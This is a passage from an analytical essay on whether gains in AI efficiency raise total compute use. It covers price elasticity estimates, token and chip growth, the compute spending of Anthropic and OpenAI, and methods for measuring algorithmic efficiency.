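The theory is a better argument against a lasting lead than against large training budgets. If a model's value rises in direct proportion to the fall in its loss, *V* in the illustration above becomes *K* − *c*/(*AT*)^0.155. Value then has a ceiling of *K*, but it approaches that ceiling so slowly that doubling efficiency reduces the best *T* by only about 9%. The rebound is about 82%, so the developer would still put most of the gain into a better model.

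Loss may also be a poor guide to value. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability because, for example, words that depend on arithmetic make up a tiny part of ordinary text. They are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from trial and error or from their own output, since these can do more than imitate human writing.

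A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson revised the argument with two colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a performance measure with an upper limit, but need not close on one without a limit. Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, a measure that cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can complete with acceptable reliability, and task length has no maximum.

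Both measures can describe the same agent. Suppose a task has many steps, the agent fails at each step with probability ε, and any failure ruins the task. The agent then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. If ε falls from 1% to 0.5%, accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5%, but the length of task the agent has an even chance of finishing doubles from about 69 steps to 138.

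The best training budget depends on what customers pay for. Suppose ε falls with effective compute at the rate in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law, so that it is proportional to (*AT*)^−0.155. Doubling efficiency then lowers the best *T* by about 9%, as before, if customers pay in proportion to accuracy per step, but raises it by about 14% if they pay in proportion to task length. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the commercial case for ever more compute depends on which kinds of performance developers can charge for, and they call for more research on how revenue grows with compute.

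### Competition and the replacement of labour

A developer may have reason to keep spending even after its models are good enough for most purposes, because a rival's model might be slightly better. Pilz and colleagues point to financial trading, lawsuits and the competition for people's attention, where a small advantage can win most of the reward. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest, which the leading developer could win every time even as the gap in scores shrank towards zero.

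Competition of this kind is a good reason to expect developers to use up their efficiency gains, but a weaker reason to expect their budgets to grow. Suppose two developers compete for a market of fixed value, and each one's share of sales equals its share of their combined effective compute. If both become twice as efficient, their shares stay the same, and so does the benefit of buying another unit of compute. A developer that bought less compute would lose customers to the other, and neither has a reason to buy more unless the market grows. In this fixed market, both therefore buy as much compute as before, which is a rebound of exactly 100%.

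Developers who fear falling behind also have to weigh the risk of bankruptcy. In the 2026 interview, Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would gain a company much more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor were spending a trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said a company could destroy itself if it bought that much compute and the revenue came a year late. Fortune (2026) reported the same reason for Anthropic's relatively cautious spending. Amodei was confident that the technology would arrive soon, but less sure when it would bring in revenue.

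Imitation makes it harder to judge whether a developer would spend efficiency gains on larger training runs. Patel argued that a leading lab that stopped training new models would be profitable for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. The access effect therefore pushes leaders to train again soon, but it also gives each model less time to earn back its cost, which is a reason to spend less on training it.

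Barnett replies to the saturation argument that AI may come to replace human labour. An employer might be glad to have a thousand more capable workers. Barnett has argued elsewhere that AI able to do all remote work would probably more than double GDP. In the illustration, value would still have a ceiling, but one so far above today's revenue that developers could ignore it for years. This is the most plausible way for budgets to keep growing, since the market would grow with the models' abilities. It depends on models becoming able to do those jobs, which a scaling law for loss cannot establish.

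Cheaper AI could also change how businesses use it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models companies that respond to lower prices by adopting more complex agents, which use more tokens per task. Demand then grows more than it would if companies only bought more of the same service.

Both of these arguments apply most directly to inference, but money from inference can pay for training. The chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated in 2026 that a megawatt of computing capacity cost a developer about $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one. A developer with such margins can spend the difference on training its next model, though whether it should depends on how much a better model would earn.

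Amodei expects the size of the economy to limit spending on training eventually. In the 2026 interview he said compute was growing about threefold a year, but he thought the economy might grow by only 10% to 20%, even with powerful AI. Spending on training cannot outpace the economy indefinitely, so at some point developers would have to rely on better methods and cheaper chips to keep improving their models.

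## Has the use of AI compute risen as AI became cheaper?

AI has become much cheaper since 2023, and people use far more of it. The demand claim is also that the lower price caused the increase in use, and that the increase was large enough to raise total compute. This is much harder to establish, because almost everything else about the market changed at the same time.

### How fast has the price fallen?

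The price per token can mislead, because many newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Researchers therefore track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated this cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for them. The prices came from archived web pages and covered April 2024 to November 2025. The paper then fitted a trend to the models that offered the best value at the time. The cost of a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year on competition mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average rate of decline was similar for software engineering, but that estimate used so few models that the data were also consistent with no progress.

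David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found a faster fall in costs, using five tests and three years of data. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives their figure as 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at a cost of $0.30 per question. Eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Some of the fall may come from developers tuning their models to popular tests, since costs fell more slowly on tests with randomised elements.

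Prices can also fall without AI using less compute. In Roodman and Emberson's data, the cost of a newly reached level of performance drops by about 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter after two years. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. If so, part of the early price drop comes from shrinking profit margins.

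Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. Among these models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for about 1.4-fold, leaving 3.2-fold (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8) for better methods.

Part of even that threefold gain comes from using more compute in training. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, or on the outputs of a larger model, so that it needs less compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. The trade is worthwhile for a model that will answer billions of questions, but looking only at inference prices overstates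 the saving because it leaves out the extra training.

### How much has use grown?

Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. By that autumn the figure was 1.3 quadrillion, according to *Jevons or Bust*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3.2 quadrillion a month. Its growth had slowed from fiftyfold a year to a little under sevenfold. For all providers worldwide, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, growing around tenfold a year.

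Tokens are a poor measure of compute because a small model uses far less compute per token than a large one. Google's total also includes the AI summaries in its search results, which users don't pay for and often don't request.

Chip sales are a closer measure of the use of AI compute. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

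The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) compares all the chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025, and finds that capacity grew 4.6-fold while peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Agents keep a long record of their earlier work in memory, so a chip's speed at running them depends heavily on its memory and its connections to other chips. Li measures capacity by estimating how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight H200s, though its advantage in raw computing power is much smaller.

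The index measures potential rather than use. The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) notes that the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput in a check with one model, Kimi K3. It also reports that Epoch AI expects slower growth, since Nvidia's next generation should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2. The 2.6-fold rise in computing power is more relevant to the demand claim. The rest of the 4.6-fold rise is a kind of efficiency gain, because better-balanced chips get more inference out of each operation.

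Cheaper hardware explains only part of the growth in chip sales. If the cost of computing power falls by 30% a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power means spending on chips rose about 1.75-fold a year. Leading developers have increased their compute spending faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The slump in chip demand that investors feared after DeepSeek did not happen.

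Token use has still grown faster than the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. If the number of tokens grows tenfold in a year, the average token must take about a third as much capacity as it did a year earlier, unless providers have moved chips from training or put many idle ones to use. Epoch AI thinks smaller and more efficient models arguably made the growth in tokens possible. This is a weaker claim than Jevons's, because efficiency may have let providers meet demand that would have appeared anyway.

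### Do customers buy more when the price falls?

Many commentators simply compare prices and quantities over time. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites analysts at the consultancy Bain, who found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed rose by 450%. It also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who called the combination of falling prices and rising use "Jevons paradox in action". a16z has similar figures for OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. The price per token on OpenRouter fell to about a third of its February 2025 level by late that year, and paid use grew fivefold.

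If price had been the only cause, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.5 in Bain's figures and 1.5 in OpenRouter's, both well above 1, the threshold for a Jevons paradox. But if better models and new products would have raised use 2.75-fold even at the old price, then halving the price only doubled use, and the elasticity in Bain's figures is exactly 1. If use would have grown fourfold anyway, the elasticity is about 0.5. Bain itself attributes much of the growth to such causes, saying that companies felt compelled to upgrade to better models and that agents used more tokens per query as they took on harder tasks.

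Rogelberg also reports that spending on language models has doubled since late 2025, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data. That figure is doubtful as a measure of the whole market because the index appears to track price rather than total spending. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite*, a French report on the same price declines, describes the index as tracking the price of a million tokens, which was $0.97 on 1 September 2026.

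*State of AI* (2026) instead compared models with each other, plotting each model's price against its use across 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which would be an elasticity of about 0.06. This almost certainly understates how much buyers respond to price, because expensive models are usually better. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens and was among the most popular models, while Qwen 2 7B cost $0.05 and attracted little use. The comparison shows that a low price isn't enough to sell a weak model, but not how use of Claude Sonnet 4 would have changed at half the price.

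*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant estimate, using records from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It reports preliminary short-run elasticities "just above one" and concludes that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox. Elasticities this close to one support that conclusion. With an elasticity of 1.1, doubling efficiency would raise the use of compute by about 7%, and might lower it if compute is only part of the cost of the service.

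However, Jevons's argument depends on how the whole market responds in the long run. When a single model gets cheaper, some of its extra use comes from customers who leave its rivals, which adds little or nothing to total use. Customers have much less reason to switch when all models get cheaper together. The mix of new use and switching varies a lot from case to case. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took business from competitors. To the extent that an elasticity reflects switching between rivals, it overstates the increase in total use from cheaper AI.

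A short time horizon has the opposite effect. A software company can respond to a price cut immediately by running its existing product more often, but it needs months to design a product that would have been too expensive before, and its customers need time to adopt it. Jevons expected most of the growth in coal use to come from new applications of this kind. The long-run elasticity for AI could therefore be well above 1, but the market is too young for anyone to have measured it.

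Buyers can also respond by choosing a better model, which a token count would miss. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in a later article also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Yet the average price customers paid per token, weighted by use, stayed fairly flat, according to Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a summary of a talk on this research. Customers had moved to stronger models. According to a passage quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. These customers behaved like the developer that keeps its old training budget and uses the whole efficiency gain to improve quality.

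Users who want the best available model pay more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, users who insist on the higher score pay ten times what the lower score used to cost. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get its o3 model's highest score on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

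### What happened when companies ran out of budget?

Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in 2026 that the company had spent its AI budget for the year in four months, as employees increasingly used the coding agent Claude Code. Rogelberg cites Bloomberg's reporting that Uber then capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee.

The overspending is evidence of strong demand, since Uber's staff found far more uses for AI than the company had planned for. But the staff weren't paying for it, so they had reason to use it even for jobs that were worth less than it cost. Some technology companies had also encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". The early surge therefore probably overstates how much AI Uber would choose to buy at that price.

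The cap shows that Uber was not willing to pay for unlimited use, at least until it could see more of the benefit. The limit is still generous, at $18,000 a year per employee. Epoch AI mentions reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, which would reach Uber's monthly cap in five days.

An employee who always reaches Uber's $1,500 monthly cap will use twice as many tokens if the price halves, so the elasticity is exactly 1 and the company saves nothing. For spending to grow, the company has to raise the cap or more employees have to reach it. Bain expects that companies will eventually spend 70% of their operating expenses on staff and 30% on tokens. At that ratio, Uber's cap would be enough only for employees who cost up to $42,000 a year, so Bain's forecast implies much higher limits for well-paid engineers.

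### What do older chips rent for?

The rent for an older chip is a rough market price for one more unit of compute. That rent should normally fall as newer chips do the same work for less, especially when a GB300 can replace eight H200s. But SemiAnalysis and Asianet Newsable reported that rents for Nvidia's older chips rose for much of 2026, before The Information described a surplus in late November.

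The rise suggests that demand at the old price was growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI had predicted such a shortage in May, based on its estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. It expected tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. Anthropic was already reducing its customers' quotas at busy times.

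In a shortage, sales figures mainly reflect how many chips factories can make, so the 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold may understate the growth in demand. If the demand claim is true, rents should rise when chips are scarce, but a popular new product would raise them too. The November surplus may not mean that demand fell, since a large delivery of new chips can push rents down even while demand is growing.

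### What else raised demand?

How much of the growth in compute came from efficiency depends almost entirely on the elasticity. The rough, illustrative calculation below assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by 30% in a year, that methods became three times as efficient, and that compute is the only cost of AI services. The last column shows how much other causes must have raised demand to explain the 2.6-fold growth in the chips' total computing power in the year to mid-2026.

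| Elasticity | Effect of cheaper chips on compute use | Effect of better methods on compute use | Growth due to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2× | 0.58× | 3.8× |
| 1 | 1.4× | none | 1.8× |
| 1.4 | 1.6× | 1.6× | none |

If the elasticity is 1.4, cheaper chips and better methods explain all of the growth. If it is 0.5, better methods reduced the use of compute, but the reduction isn't visible because other causes raised demand nearly fourfold. We can't tell from total sales which elasticity is right.

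Many things besides lower prices could have increased the use of AI. A coding agent that can finish a day's work attracts customers who would not have used a 2023 chatbot at any price. Lower prices also can't explain much of the growth among consumers. Epoch AI points out that the big subscriptions have mostly kept the same price, such as $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, although subscribers now get much better models.

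Investors' expectations also affect chip sales, because companies order chips before they know whether customers will want them. a16z, whose parent firm invests in AI, considers a comparison with the American shale boom, in which early wells produced plenty of cash but later returns disappointed and many projects went bust. If AI companies have also overinvested, some of the growth in chip sales reflects demand that they expect but won't get.

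Improvements in model quality are particularly hard to account for, because they come partly from efficiency. Holding quality constant isolates the effect of price, but it leaves out the extra use that efficiency brings by making models better. If quality is allowed to vary, efficiency gets credit for improvements that came from larger training budgets. The estimate of just above 1 may therefore be too low as a measure of efficiency's full effect on demand, even if it is accurate for price alone.

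A price cut on an existing model would be a cleaner test, because the model's quality would stay the same. But Gundlach and colleagues found only one such cut among the proprietary models in their data, so nearly every fall in the price of proprietary AI has come with a new model.

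## Where has developers' compute gone as training became more efficient?

Developers use compute to build their next models as well as to serve customers. Some leading models of 2025 and 2026 took less training compute than earlier growth would suggest, yet the leading developers' spending on compute kept growing three- or fourfold a year.

### Some leading models took less training compute than expected

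OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips averaged 35% of their peak speed, the training used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 300 times as much as GPT-3.

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, came out later in 2025 and took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it to be useful, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining still took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's "reasoning"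 models, starting with o1 in 2024, then got large improvements from reinforcement learning.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's models on pretraining loss (lower is better) and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
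|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-4o, judging by the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, and scored 10 points higher. Epoch AI assumed that training o1 and similar models added only 1% to 30% to their base models' training compute, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, because the 1% to 30% is an assumption and GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training. But it helps explain why OpenAI would choose more post-training over another very large pretraining run.

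Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Scaling up post-training would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon. Epoch AI predicted that once OpenAI had learned to use more compute in post-training, its next flagship would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has fallen a lot since. This doesn't confirm Epoch AI's prediction, since either larger training runs or better methods can lower the loss.

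Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. That total includes post-training, according to the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models took and that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

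GPT-4.5's training run had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP almost two years earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. If that trend had continued from GPT-4.5, the largest runs would have exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

However, Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more compute. He guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a still larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027. If those guesses are right, Anthropic's largest training runs are still growing quickly, and its typical models are much smaller.

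Anthropic's typical runs may have grown too. Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay on DeepSeek that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million would have paid for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2026 model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have used about five times as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some of the compute that contributes to a model can also be spent outside its training run. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, or distil a large model into a smaller one. Epoch AI points out that regulations based on training compute often don't count this work, even though it can use a lot of compute and make models much better.

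### Total spending kept growing

In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

If the cost of computing power keeps falling by 30% a year, compute grows about 5.7-fold a year when spending grows fourfold, and about 4.3-fold when spending grows threefold. The developers' total compute has therefore grown about as fast as the largest training runs used to grow, even though many of their recent models fell below that trend.

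Anthropic's IPO filing gives a rough breakdown of its spending. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which had to estimate the last two rows.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
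| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4× |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

At least 71% of the increase in Anthropic's compute bill went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, but the cost of serving customers only a little more than doubled, partly because Anthropic did not have enough compute to meet demand. Even so, the usual Jevons explanation, that cheap AI attracts more customers, is incomplete at best, because the growth in the bill came mostly from research and development (R&D).

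Training the released models can't account for most of this R&D spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour and that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of the chip's peak speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cost between $120 million and $560 million on the type of Nvidia chip they consider. Five such runs at the middle of that range would cost about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months. Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and may pay different prices, but the estimate would have to be far too low for released models to have used most of the money.

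### What the rest of the compute does

The most detailed breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI starts from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted the full $2 billion in 2024 and put total R&D compute at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

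These final training runs cost about $500 million altogether, or 10% of spending on R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The documents included projections for the last months of 2024, and the two-year assumption could be wrong. But if OpenAI's research compute for the year cost only $1 billion, the final runs' share would still be 12%.

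Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for about 23% of that spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, though that is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

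Denain and Wu thought that developers behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix failed jobs, whereas developers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. If OpenAI's other R&D work got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would have made up about 18% of its R&D compute in FLOP. Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model has to generate many attempted answers. Denain and Wu assume it reaches 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed. As developers shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a training run with fewer FLOP could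 therefore occupy just as many chips.

A breakdown for one year doesn't show whether final runs once took a larger share. The move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is better evidence of a change. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, or 8% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If GPT-5's final run cost no more than GPT-4.5's, its share was below 5%. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

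Developers also run their own models more to help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. By Anthropic's measure, Claude had led 26% of the company's AI R&D work since August. The agents' work is inference, but Anthropic counts it mainly as R&D in its accounts. The filing does not separate it from training and experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth in R&D spending comes from agents.

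AI that helps with research can also make experiments more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and *E* is R&D compute, then

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$$

The extra progress from one more unit of compute is proportional to (*L*/*E*)^0.55, where *L* is research labour and *E* is compute. If AI agents quadruple research labour, another unit of compute produces 2.1 times as much progress as before, because researchers have more good ideas to test. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the developer should then keep adding compute until it has also quadrupled.

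Tadepalli concludes that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute in proportion to the help it got from AI. The exact proportion depends on the two exponents adding up to one, which is an assumption. If they added up to less, the best increase in compute would be smaller. But the basic argument is plausible as long as ideas and experiments complement each other, and it gives developers a reason to buy compute even if their final training runs never grow. (Whether the extra experiments actually lead to better algorithms is a separate question, which belongs to the supply claim.)

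### A smaller training run in a larger budget

Suppose a developer's methods become three times as efficient in one year. The numbers below are invented, and compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Use of compute | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 10 | 5 |
| Experiments and unreleased models | 55 | 200 |
| AI agents for the developer's own staff | 5 | 60 |
| Serving customers | 30 | 135 |
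| Total | 100 | 400 |

The final training run uses half as much compute as before, and its share of the developer's compute falls from 10% to just over 1%. The new model is still better than the old one, because 5 units of compute now achieve what used to take 15.

The rise in total compute is not necessarily a Jevons paradox. Training the second year's model with the old methods would have taken 15 units, so the efficiency gain saved 10. To calculate the rebound, we also need to know how much compute the developer would have used that year without the gain:

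- If it would have used 405 units, the saving should have brought that down to 395. It used 400, so the rebound was 50%.
- If it would have used 400 anyway, it moved the whole saving to other work, and the rebound was 100%.
- If it would have used only 380, the saving should have brought that down to 370. The rebound was 300%, a large Jevons paradox.

Total compute quadruples in all three cases. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know to within about 1% how much compute the developer would have used without the new methods, and nobody can estimate that so precisely for a real company. If the new methods also reduced the compute needed for experiments and inference, the saving would be larger and its effect easier to see, but the outsider would still have to guess how much compute the developer would have used otherwise.

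### Does the demand claim hold for models, developers or the industry?

The demand claim is least accurate for individual models, because a gain in efficiency doesn't always lead to a larger training run. OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which took less training compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below a level of training compute that GPT-4.5 had probably passed. Developers may still use ever more compute for their largest models, as Nesov expects of Anthropic.

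The claim is much more plausible for developers as a whole. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and reports that customers have consistently wanted more than Anthropic could supply. If a training run at such a company needs fewer chips, researchers or customers can use the freed chips immediately. The rebound should therefore be close to 100% in the short run.

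The rebound in compute use is unlikely to be far above 100% in the short run, because Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. A better method can change how Anthropic uses its chips within months, but it can't do much to change how many chips the company has that soon. Anthropic can rent some extra capacity at short notice, and it bought $5 billion worth when demand exceeded its supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It paid significantly more for this capacity than under its long-term contracts.

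New orders are therefore a better guide to the long-run response. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in its amended filing of November 2026, so it did not respond to more efficient training by planning for less compute. But its revenue also grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third, which would have been a good reason to order more chips even if its training methods had stopped improving. The orders don't establish a rebound above 100%, though they are consistent with one.

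Compute growth at the leading developers is also a poor measure of growth in the industry's total compute. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to them, according to Epoch AI, so they can expand by taking over chips that other companies would have used. For example, Epoch AI reports that SpaceX built large data centres for its own AI models and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. This increases Anthropic's compute but not the world's supply of chips.

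This helps explain how Anthropic's compute could grow more than fivefold a year while the computing power of all AI chips sold grew only about 2.5-fold. Leading developers can't increase their share of the industry's compute forever. Epoch AI argues that the whole industry would have to build faster for scaling to continue, even though its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it can't, chip supply will limit the industry's total compute, however efficient training becomes.

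## How fast has algorithmic efficiency risen, and is the trend regular?

The leading developers' compute has been growing roughly four- to sixfold a year. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, so nobody can say with confidence which of the two has grown faster. The estimates vary so widely partly because of limited data and partly because researchers use "algorithmic efficiency" to mean different things.

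### Following the least compute that reaches a score

The more direct method follows the compute needed for one level of performance:

1. Choose a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and find the first model that reached it.
2. Go through later models in order of release, and keep each one that reached the level with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Plot the training compute of these models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line.
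4. Read the yearly fall in compute from the slope.

Hernandez and Brown's early comparison of image-recognition networks found that the compute needed to train a network to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI.) Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten widely used benchmarks, and fitted a separate line at each of several index levels. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was nearly 60-fold. Scher's best guess, after considering other evidence, was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

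Each line is based on only a few models, so one odd model can change the result enormously. At one level, Scher's line implied that compute fell 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute would fall about 240 million-fold in a year. OpenAI and xAI probably just differed in how efficiently they trained their models, but the method counts the difference as a month of progress.

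Ho and colleagues used the method only to check their main result. Across ten ranges of capability, they got yearly falls between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

### Measuring what compute leaves unexplained

The other method subtracts the effect of compute and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

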